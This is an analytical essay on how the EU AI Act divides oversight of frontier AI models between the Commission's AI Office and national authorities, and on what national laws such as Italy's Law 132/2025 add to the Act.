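# How uneven national implementation could fragment oversight of frontier AI models

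## Shared rules, national implementation and the ways they can diverge

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same trained network can write, program and analyse, and other companies build it into their own products. Laws set different thresholds for which models they cover, usually based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU's AI Act calls its category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as one addition or one multiplication.

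Developers train frontier AI models in a few places and sell them nearly everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. Governments elsewhere have reason to share rules, since few of them could win many concessions from a foreign developer alone. But shared rules are often applied by national authorities working under national law, so one model can face several versions of the same rule. It is unclear whether those versions let developers choose a lenient supervisor, subject them to contradictory tests or leave hazards unmonitored, or whether they add little more than paperwork. The best place to study this is the EU, where 27 states share one AI law.

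### What overseeing a frontier model involves

Most oversight work consists of getting information from the developer and acting on it. The developer keeps technical documentation, publishes a summary of its training material, and tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Some of these evaluations use fixed sets of questions, while others use red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. According to Bengio and colleagues, red-teaming results vary with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the tools the model can use. Two competent teams can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

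The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as lawmakers revised it in July 2026. Under that text, after release, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also report them to national authorities "as appropriate", a phrase that is open to some interpretation. Developers may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code, to show that they comply with the Act. Those who decline to use it must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. These duties are enforced through orders to fix the model, restrict it or take it off the market, and through fines.

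### How much room the law leaves to states

EU law comes mainly in two forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state from the day it takes effect, and people can invoke it in national courts. EUR-Lex's official summary *European Union regulations* gives the REACH rules on chemicals as an example. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to reach it through its own legislation. States generally have two years to write a directive into national law, a step called transposition. The working time directive, the example in EUR-Lex's *European Union directives*, requires rest periods and a limit on the working week, and each of the 27 member states applies these requirements through its own law.

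If a state fails to transpose a sufficiently clear directive on time, a person can sometimes rely on the directive against the state but, as EUR-Lex explains, not against another private party. A missing national law can therefore leave someone without a claim against a company even after the EU has adopted a directive.

Shared rules also differ in whether states may go further than they require. Under minimum harmonisation, states may. The working time rules, for example, let a state require longer rest periods. Under maximum harmonisation, states may neither fall short of the shared rule nor exceed it. The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices works this way, and Britain, then a member, had to cut back its Trade Descriptions Act of 1968 to comply. Many EU laws mix the two approaches clause by clause, so a law's title is a poor guide to how much freedom it leaves states.

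The AI Act is a regulation. States do not transpose it, and the obligations in its text are the same in Lisbon and Helsinki. It also works largely by maximum harmonisation. Its drafters worried that diverging national AI rules would split the market, a concern they set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3*, the law firm's copy of one of the Act's introductory paragraphs. Recital 1, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, accordingly bars states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. (An AI system is the product that people use; the model is the trained network inside it.)

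Lawyers call this displacement of lower-level law by higher-level law pre-emption. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, treats pre-emption as the Act's main effect: the Act occupies nearly the whole field of AI systems but places real duties on only a fraction of them. On that reading, a state may have lost the power to regulate risks that the Act leaves unregulated. The argument is about AI systems and does not settle how far the Act displaces national laws in neighbouring areas. The Act also lets states protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, and it leaves their national security powers untouched.

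Under *Article 70*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, each state must still name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market. It must also name at least one notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies, the private or public organisations that certify products under EU law. The state has to give these authorities enough money and enough staff who understand the technology. Under *Chapter XII*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it also sets penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. Each state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI systems before release, in operation by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments delayed that deadline by a year.

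Twenty-seven national administrations each apply the same text. The Commission supervises the frontier models itself, which removes part of the problem, but national authorities still oversee most of the systems around them.

### Four kinds of divergence

A national add-on is any requirement, lawful or not, that goes beyond what the shared rule demands. Its lawfulness depends on the kind of harmonisation and on the exceptions in the shared rule. For example, a state that gave employees a veto over AI monitoring at work would be adding to the AI Act, probably lawfully, because the Act allows rules more favourable to workers. The state could not rely on that exception to introduce a new licence for chatbots.

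States can also differ because the shared rule offers them a choice. Live facial recognition by police is the clearest case in the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 37* shows that a state may allow it for all the purposes the Act permits, for some of them, or for none. A state that does not allow it is using an option in the Act rather than adding to EU law.

Under-implementation means applying shared rules late, partially or without enforcement. EU member states were due to publish contact details for their market surveillance and notifying authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026 the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu found the designation of national authorities clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria had a service desk to help people with the Act but had not appointed either type of authority. Directives are also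 implemented late. In September 2026 the Commission sent warning letters to 18 countries that had not reported full transposition of parts of the EU's electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The Commission is pursuing some 2,000 breaches of EU law in total, including late transposition, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026).

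Divergence is hardest to see when authorities enforce identical text differently. Two authorities can have the same statute and powers, yet one may inspect every year while the other waits for complaints. Under the Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance is safe from administrative fines, so what it must do to avoid them depends largely on how strict that guidance is. Different enforcement can resemble the use of an option the Act permits. A parliament that writes low fines into its penalty law is using such an option, while an authority that never imposes the fines available to it is enforcing differently. The company may notice no difference, but changing the outcome would be up to parliament in the first case and the authority in the second.

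### Why "gold-plating" is the wrong word for all of them

Critics of national add-ons call them gold-plating. The European Commission's 2025 strategy for the single market ranked gold-plating second among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to trade within the EU, and national leaders called for restraint in March 2026, according to a Commission letter to member states (European Commission, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched a pact against it in October, to be signed by the end of the year, according to *Von der Leyen lancia il Patto contro il gold-plating* (Ressese, 2026).

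The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) defines gold-plating as a wider scope, stricter rules or obligations beyond what the EU act requires. Needlessly burdensome procedures "can also be considered gold-plating". The Commission's subsequent questionnaire for businesses, *EU Survey for Stakeholders on Gold-plating* (2026), uses the term much more broadly. It includes the removal of exemptions that the EU act allows, which is often a permitted option, and "stringent or divergent" interpretations of EU definitions. It also includes stricter penalties and frequent inspections, which are enforcement. The survey therefore groups three of the four kinds of divergence under one label.

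Using one label for all of these practices is defensible in a survey of costs, because a firm that sells in 27 countries pays for an extra form whether a parliament or a cautious official invented it. The label is less suitable for studying oversight, since frequent inspections may be a pure nuisance or may be necessary to apply the law. The survey includes questions about what the practices cost firms but none about what they prevent. It also has a question on whether other member states have implemented the same legislation "in a less burdensome way", which would favour a state that has hired no inspectors.

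Using "gold-plating" to cover under-implementation as well would add to the confusion, though loose talk about "fragmentation" encourages it. Gold-plating adds national requirements to EU rules and can be lawful. Under-implementation lowers requirements in practice, and missing the deadline for naming an authority is a breach. The remedies also have little in common. The European Commission wants more exhaustive regulations and complete harmonisation, which can stop a parliament from adding rules but cannot make a state set up or staff an authority. The AI Act is already a regulation, and in June 2026 six states still had no clear authority for it. Differences in enforcement need other remedies, such as common guidance or joint inspections, and options that the law gives states will remain until lawmakers remove them.

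No one has a good official count of the stricter measures that states add when they transpose EU directives. States can flag these measures in a shared database, but the European Commission concedes that "in practice this option is not being used".

### Three possible harms, and what would show them

According to Bengio and colleagues, countries without strong international coordination find it harder to deal with harms that cross borders, firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules, governments of unequal capacity, and incompatible standards that split markets or make safety measures less effective. But coordination also constrains sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, can involve long negotiations, and makes it harder to fit rules to local institutions. Bengio and colleagues present these effects as possibilities, without estimating their size or recommending a policy,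 so evidence is needed to establish which of them occur.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging to fall under the more lenient of several authorities or rules. Relocation is the familiar form, but a firm might instead choose where to file or seek an approval. Showing arbitrage for frontier models would require a developer with a real choice of supervisor, a difference in strictness between the candidates, and a lenient result that held beyond the state that gave it. The last condition is easiest to meet where the law provides a passport, an approval by one state that opens the markets of all the others. A developer's address is weak evidence of arbitrage, since companies also choose countries for taxes, language and staff. A move soon after two states' rules diverged would be much stronger evidence. The concern would be weaker if the same body supervised the developer wherever it settled.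 Leaving the EU would not avoid the AI Act either, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

Evaluation demands would be inconsistent if authorities required substantively different tests of the same model, so that the developer could not use one set of results for both. For example, they might set different danger thresholds, or deadlines that force the developer to test an unfinished version for one country and the final version for another. If authorities accept each other's results, or if only the forms differ, the problem is just administrative burden. Conflicting results are not enough to prove conflicting demands, because red-teaming varies so much from team to team. Some duplication may even help, since a second independent team could find flaws the first one missed. Bengio and colleagues warn that flaws often escape detection,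 particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Showing harm therefore requires evidence of contradictory orders, or of repeat paperwork keeping safety staff from safety work, rather than just a count of tests.

Weaker oversight is the most serious of the three and the hardest to observe. Differences between countries' rules are not enough to show it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause catastrophe, argues that coordination doesn't require identical regulation everywhere but must address the gaps that cross-border development and use create. Evidence of such a gap would be a legal duty that no authority enforces, or an incident report that stays with one regulator while another holds the power to act. Evidence against a gap would be a second authority catching what the first one missed, or a developer fixing a model for all users because one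 strict country demanded it. Total fines don't show whether oversight is weak, because a country with no fines may have companies that comply or nobody checking them. A better test is whether the same fault in the same model, affecting several countries at once, draws a response in only some of them.

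## Which powers over frontier models sit with the Commission and which stay national

The AI Act splits supervision according to what a company puts on the market. A developer that sells access to a model and also runs a chatbot on it has separate duties for each, and different authorities may supervise them. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work, and it has its own duties.

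### The models themselves

Chapter V of the Act contains the rules for general-purpose models. Article 88, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" that chapter and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority therefore cannot fine a developer for skipping its model's risk assessment, or demand a second assessment under the same rules. This applies wherever in the EU the developer has its office, and even if it has none there.

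For the duties in Chapter V, this removes the choice of supervisor that regulatory arbitrage depends on. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that central fining also avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection enforcement across 27 national authorities. That seems right for the models, but it doesn't apply to most products that contain them.

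The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Commission's enforcement powers are set out in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a developer must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. The AI Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate an EU-wide risk, without showing that the developer's information was insufficient.

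The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how deeply the Commission can evaluate a model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. This is sensible because a developer that saw the test questions could tune the model to them. Outside experts may do the testing. The Commission looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence.

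Article 93 lets the Commission issue orders, which the Act calls requests. The Commission can tell a developer to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has first produced "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

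In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a preliminary finding of infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. A developer facing such an order might argue that an implementing regulation cannot grant so large a power, because the Act authorises the Commission to set out only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards in it. But Article 93 of the Act already lets the Commission restrict a model, which weakens that argument.

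Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, above €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The 3% ceiling also applies to withholding information or access. Christoph gives a 1% ceiling for those failures, but that figure belongs to the Act's separate rules on AI systems.

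National authorities can still ask the Commission, under Article 88, to use its powers over a model where that is "necessary and proportionate" to their own work, though the article sets no deadline for a reply. Companies that build on the model can complain to the AI Office. The Act's scientific panel can issue an alert by simple majority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

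### Systems built on the models

National authorities supervise AI systems unless the Act says otherwise. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a March briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls the arrangement a hybrid and reports researchers' view that its decentralised side dominates. In July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), increased the AI Office's share of supervision.

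The amended *Article 75* makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for a system in two situations. The first is when the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. EU competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. If the AI Office follows that meaning, a developer cannot change supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary, but national authorities will still supervise a product that a minority investor builds on the model.

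The other situation is when the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, reserves that status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission already supervises these services under the Act. According to the recitals of the amending law, the risk assessments and audits the Act requires should be the starting point for examining the AI in these services.

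Four exceptions send a developer's own systems back to national authorities:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety law, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

The reason, according to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, is that responsibility should stay national, particularly where a sector has its own supervision. *Article 74* of the AI Act accordingly assigns banks' high-risk systems to the national financial supervisor and those in medical devices to the authority that already checks such devices. It names no authority for critical infrastructure, so each member state chooses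 one.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, the exception does not cover police forces. This will rarely matter, because few police forces train general-purpose models, though a bank might. All four exceptions apply only where one company made both the model and the system, and the rule on very large platforms has no exceptions.

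The Commission has exclusive competence over providers, and over deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

Where the AI Office is in charge, it has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and Articles 75a to 75d set out how it may use them. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the measure is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can accept binding commitments, impose fines, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of its decisions.

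The AI Office also takes over pre-release certification of systems that need an outside assessment. The developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body, so the developer loses most of its freedom to shop around for a lenient certifier. Few systems are affected, because the exceptions return regulated products to national authorities and, among the rest, only biometric systems currently need such an assessment.

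National authorities keep a supporting role. They help with inspections, and the AI Office must warn a country's authority before withdrawing a system from that country's market. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Article 75 does not require the Office to inform the other 26 member states.

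A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. It goes through the state's single point of contact, which complicates this step for a state that has not appointed one. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, state that it will act or explain why it won't. The developer may have replaced the model by then. If the AI Office declines to act, Article 75 gives the national authority no power to take over the case.

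### One model in five places

Suppose a Californian developer releases a frontier model in the EU and appoints a legal representative in Ireland. The model is then used in five places. The Commission supervises the model in all five, but supervision of the systems built on it differs from place to place.

| Deployment | Supervisor | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | One company made the model and the system |
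| A recruitment tool from an unrelated software firm | National authority | The firm made the system but not the model |
| The developer's own system for balancing an electricity grid | National authority | Critical infrastructure is an exception |
| An assistant that a very large platform built into its service | AI Office | The system is part of the platform |
| An unrelated employer using the developer's product | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the employer | Exclusive competence does not reach unrelated deployers |

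If a French authority thinks the chatbot breaks the Act, it sends a request to the AI Office and waits for a response. The Irish authority has no more say than the French one, but it receives copies of the AI Office's formal information requests because the provider's representative is in Ireland.

The recruitment firm is an integrator, Teichmann's (2026) term in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* for a company that embeds someone else's model in its own product and decides what the product is for. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the firm has to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight, but it depends on the developer for much of the information it needs. Its supervisor has the same difficulty and is one step further from the developer. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model,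 and has made "all appropriate efforts" to get it, the AI Office must supply the information that the Office itself considers relevant within 30 days.

Each market surveillance authority also covers its own national market. A recruitment tool sold in five countries has five potential supervisors, and the Act has no equivalent of the lead authority that data protection law uses in cross-border cases. National market surveillance is where different readings of the Act are most likely to affect a product built on a frontier model.

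If the recruitment firm retrained the model heavily enough, it could become the provider of a new model. The AI Office would then take over supervision, because the firm would have developed both the model and the system. Teichmann describes the threshold for becoming a new provider as one of the Act's significant grey areas. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a third of the original training compute, which for a frontier model is far beyond a recruitment firm's budget.

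In the electricity case, the national authority is still in charge even though the developer made both the model and the system. The exception covers AI that works as a safety component in running the infrastructure, so it would not cover the grid operator's customer-service chatbot. If operators in three countries bought the same system, three national authorities could examine it, but each could compel information about the underlying model only through the Commission.

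In the platform case, the supervisor depends on who provides the assistant. If the platform built the assistant on the developer's model, the platform is the provider and the AI Office supervises it. If the platform switched on a finished assistant that the developer supplies, the developer is the provider and the AI Office supervises the developer. A national authority then supervises the platform's compliance with its own duties under the AI Act, because the platform is a deployer unrelated to the provider.

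An employer that uses the developer's product to draft letters is an ordinary deployer. If it starts using the product to rank job applicants, it turns a general product into a high-risk system and may become that system's provider under Article 25. The developer then stops being the provider for that use, but it must help the employer with documents and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Supervision of the system would probably pass entirely to the national authority, although one could argue against this because Article 75 assigns supervision according to who developed the system, and the employer did not develop it.

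For now, much of this is preparation, because the high-risk duties for recruitment and infrastructure do not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until then, the supervisors mainly enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have covered systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

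### How far a state may add its own rules

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, but that does not by itself stop a national parliament from legislating, because a separate national duty would not be part of Chapter V. Whether a member state may create such a duty depends on the Act's legal form and on the EU treaties.

Because the Act applies directly, a national court must set aside any national law that conflicts with it. Member states have to pass laws on authorities and penalties, but they may not weaken the Act's duties or replace its definitions with their own.

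Recital 1 bars national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly authorise, which leaves states few openings beyond worker protection and police facial recognition. The 2026 amendments added another by letting a state permit real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and machinery if it adopts a framework for them and notifies the Commission. The Act also leaves EU law on consumer protection and product safety in place. In Osborne Clarke's text, that clause refers to "other Union legal acts", so it does not obviously protect a purely national consumer rule.

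A state that wants to depart from the AI Act on other grounds has to use Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers laws that harmonise the single market and is the Act's main legal basis. Article 114(4) lets a state keep an existing law that conflicts with the EU rule for reasons such as public security, health or the environment. Article 114(5) lets it introduce a new one only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU adopted the shared rule.

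A national parliament might want developers to obtain a licence before they release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the country had no such law when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it could not use Article 114(4), which only lets states keep existing laws. Article 114(5) allows new laws but would hardly help, because they must protect the environment or working conditions and address a problem specific to that state, such as unusual soil or groundwater. The danger from the model is the same in every country where people can use it.

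The procedure is also strict. The state notifies the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the law after checking for arbitrary discrimination, disguised restrictions on trade and obstacles to the single market. If the Commission doesn't decide in time, the law counts as approved, though the Commission can take up to six more months over a complex case that involves no danger to human health. If it approves the law, it must immediately consider whether to propose changing the EU rule for everyone. Under Article 114(8), it must do the same when a state raises a specific public health problem in a harmonised field. The Commission or another member state can take a state that misuses these powers straight to the Court of Justice.

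Article 114(10) also provides for safeguard clauses, which let states take provisional measures under EU control. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, a national authority can require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This provision lets a state deal with one dangerous product, but it does not allow a general licence or cover models.

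Separately, Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products and online services. The state must normally wait three months before adopting the rule, while the Commission and other governments comment. Serious objections lengthen the wait. The Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that a company can ask a national court to disregard a technical rule that the state failed to notify. A national testing requirement for models that people use online would very likely need notification, but a law that only carries out the AI Act, for instance by naming the authority, would not. A state that notifies a rule can still lose in court if the rule is unlawful for other reasons.

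National security may be the most promising route for a state worried about frontier models, since the hazards that governments fear most include cyberattacks and weapons. The Act leaves states' national security powers untouched and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model on general sale therefore stays under the Act even if a defence ministry is a customer. In cases about communications data, the Court of Justice held in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by stating that a measure serves national security. A security service can test a model with the developer's agreement at little legal risk, but a compulsory licence for every commercial release would invite a legal challenge, even if the state called it a national security measure.

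### Does the Act harmonise everything it touches?

Lawyers disagree about how far states can legislate outside the listed exceptions. The case for full harmonisation starts with recital 1 and the purpose of Article 114, which is to remove differences between national laws that obstruct trade. The exceptions also support it, because a clause allowing better protection for workers would have been largely unnecessary if states could add protections anyway. On this view, the Act's silence about low-risk systems is deliberate and means that companies may sell them without further conditions. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* broadly takes this view.

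The opposing argument is that a recital cannot impose a ban by itself. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles, but they are not binding on their own, and no article of the AI Act repeats the ban in recital 1. EU lawmakers have put a similar ban in an article before, in Article 4 of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, which forbids states to maintain or introduce diverging provisions. Harmonisation also displaces national law only on the matter it covers, and a rule about election advertising or schools, for example, can affect AI without regulating the same matter as the Act.

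Under the recitals of the 2026 amendments, authorities should ensure that the supervision of "sectoral and national laws" does not produce overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement. This favours uniformity, but it also implies that national laws affecting AI will continue to exist. The recitals on the new ban on sexual images likewise leave room for prosecution under criminal law and for victims' remedies under national law.

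The case for full harmonisation seems stronger where a national rule covers the same risk, at the same stage, as a duty in the Act. Chapter V already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk and to reduce those risks. A state that demanded its own evaluation before release would be regulating the same thing, and would add a second condition for entering a market that the Act is meant to open with one set of rules. Article 1 lists "harmonised rules for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models" among the Act's contents, so the state would have a weak defence if it argued that recital 1 mentions AI systems and not models.

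It is less clear who may regulate a model before its release. Recital 1 includes the development of AI among the things member states may not restrict, but under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market. A state could therefore argue that a law on, for example, securing a model's weights during training falls outside the Act. That is the better argument, since the Act can hardly displace national law on activities it excludes from its own scope, although the treaty's general rules on free movement would still limit the state. Such a law would bind only developers that train models on the state's territory, and most member states have no frontier developer.

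## National AI laws and what they add to the EU AI Act

In June 2026, most member states still had no AI law of their own. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) covered 21 of them and found laws in force only in Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. Another ten had bills: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. All the bills would name authorities, define their powers and set penalties, which the AI Act already requires. Italy has gone much further, so its law is the best example of what a national law can add to the AI Act.

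### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), took effect in October 2025 and has 28 articles on subjects including children, hospitals, courts, offices and crime. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. This is hard to reconcile with several other articles, unless it applies only to the companies that make AI and not to the people who use it.

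Children under 14 need a parent's consent to access AI technologies and for the data processing that follows. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves if the company's explanations are easy to find and understand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets each member state set the age of consent for online services between 13 and 16, so the rule on data processing uses an option in EU law. The rule on access goes beyond the AI Act, which sets no minimum age for using a chatbot. The article sets no method for checking a child's age and contains no penalty of its own.

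Under the Italian law, lawyers, accountants and other members of the "intellectual professions" may use AI only for support tasks, and human intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients, in clear and simple language, which systems they use. The AI Act has no such rule for a lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot. The Italian law doesn't provide a test for when human work predominates. If a model drafts the contract in a minute and the lawyer spends an hour checking it, the lawyer could reasonably argue that human work predominated but couldn't be certain of meeting the requirement.

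Italian law allows AI to support diagnosis and treatment, but a doctor must always make the decision. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, and hospitals must have their systems checked and updated periodically. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk medical systems, whereas the Italian rules cover any AI in healthcare. Another article lets non-profit bodies, research hospitals and their private partners reuse patient data for research without fresh consent once they have removed direct identifiers, provided they inform the data-protection authority and wait 30 days. Italy relies on a public-interest exception in the GDPR to loosen this restriction on reusing data.

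The law also reserves every judicial decision for judges, makes officials solely responsible for decisions they make with AI, and requires employers to tell workers about their use of AI. The EU AI Act allows member states to add the employer rule because it protects workers.

Article 26 changes criminal law. Anyone who harms a person by spreading a deceptive AI-made image, video or voice without that person's consent faces one to five years in prison. Prosecution usually requires a complaint from the victim. Using AI to deceive citizens about the exercise of their political rights carries two to six years, and using it to manipulate markets carries two to seven. Courts can also increase the sentence for any other crime if the offender's use of AI was insidious, obstructed the defence against the crime or made its consequences worse.

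Italy gave supervision to two existing government agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the market surveillance authority and the EU's contact point, while the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) designates notified bodies. The central bank and the securities and insurance regulators supervise high-risk AI in finance. Article 27 of the Italian law requires public bodies to carry out almost all of it with the staff and money they already have, even though the AI Act requires states to fund their authorities adequately.

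### What the Commission made Italy change

Italy had to notify the bill to the Commission because it contained technical rules for online services. In early November 2024 the Commission replied with a detailed opinion, a formal objection to the draft. The opinion concerned two parts of the bill, according to Burelli (2025) in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*. The Commission warned that Italy could face infringement proceedings if it ignored the objections (Agrati, 2025).

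One part of the bill would have required a notice at the beginning and end of any content that AI had created or altered, even partly, including on streaming services. Video platforms would have had to let users declare that they had used AI. Article 50 of the AI Act already has rules on marking artificial content, but Hogan Lovells notes that the bill went further.

Burelli argues that this was unlawful gold-plating if the Act harmonises fully, but concedes that the Act leaves states enough room to make that uncertain. Burelli also argues that, whatever the degree of harmonisation, a national rule that merely repeats an EU regulation causes trouble, because people may mistake the duty for a national one and overlook that the regulation applies directly. Even a well-meant copy of the AI Act in a national statute can therefore breach EU law.

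The other disputed part directed public procurement platforms to favour AI suppliers that keep critical data in data centres in Italy. This could disadvantage a supplier with a data centre in Slovenia, for example, even though the single market is meant to protect the free movement of services.

Italy gave way only partly between the bill and the final law. It dropped the labelling rules but kept a softer preference for Italian data centres. Procurement platforms may now favour suppliers that use them, whereas the bill directed them to, and "critical" data has become "strategic" data. The final text also mentions backup and recovery systems in Italy, which the wording that Burelli quotes from the bill did not. Some members of parliament proposed adding "or of another member state of the European Union" after "national territory", which would have met the objection, but the final law does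 not include those words.

Italy replaced its own definition of an AI model with the AI Act's. Parliament also strengthened the clause that ties the law to EU rules, according to the commentary *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*. The bill had referred loosely to respect for EU law, but the enacted version requires courts to interpret the whole law in conformity with the AI Act.

The Commission's opinion did not cover the rules on healthcare and the courts, which fell outside the notification procedure. Burelli thought these rules also conflicted with the AI Act, but expected parliament to keep them in some form because they mattered more politically, and it did. Notification therefore worked fairly well against add-ons that burden products and online services, but hardly at all against rules on how doctors and judges use AI.

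### New offences by decree

Law 132/2025 left much of the detail to government decrees. Ferrari (2026), a technology lawyer, describes two draft decrees that the cabinet approved in a preliminary reading on 10 June 2026. One covers the authorities' powers, and the other covers policing and liability. In August, Zazoom's *Sull'AI l'Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech* (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved the implementing decrees.

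The decree on powers mostly just implements the AI Act. The draft, published as the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), lets supervisors demand information from providers, inspect them on site or remotely without warning, and check tests in real-world conditions. The data-protection authority oversees high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. Where a product falls under both the AI Act and an older safety law, ACN and the sector's authority check it together.

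The decree on liability is much more contentious. The Italian government's *Relazione illustrativa atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) describes 22 articles on police use of AI, crimes involving unlawfully making or using AI systems, and court procedure for victims who seek damages. Parliament had told the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, safety or state security, but it can be negligent and need not hurt anyone. Under the draft, anyone in the value chain of a high-risk system could be liable. Decode39 describes the result as a liability framework that goes beyond the EU regulation.

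Italy can reasonably argue that its offence is one of the effective penalties the AI Act tells states to set, since these can include prison. That argument holds only if the offence punishes a breach of a duty in the Act. Parliament's instructions did not limit "safety measures" to those in the Act, so on that wording a court could convict a manager for lacking a measure the Act never required, and the offence would go beyond the Act. Even where the duties match, a prosecutor and a judge would decide whether the measures were good enough, and they might disagree with the market surveillance authority that had approved them.

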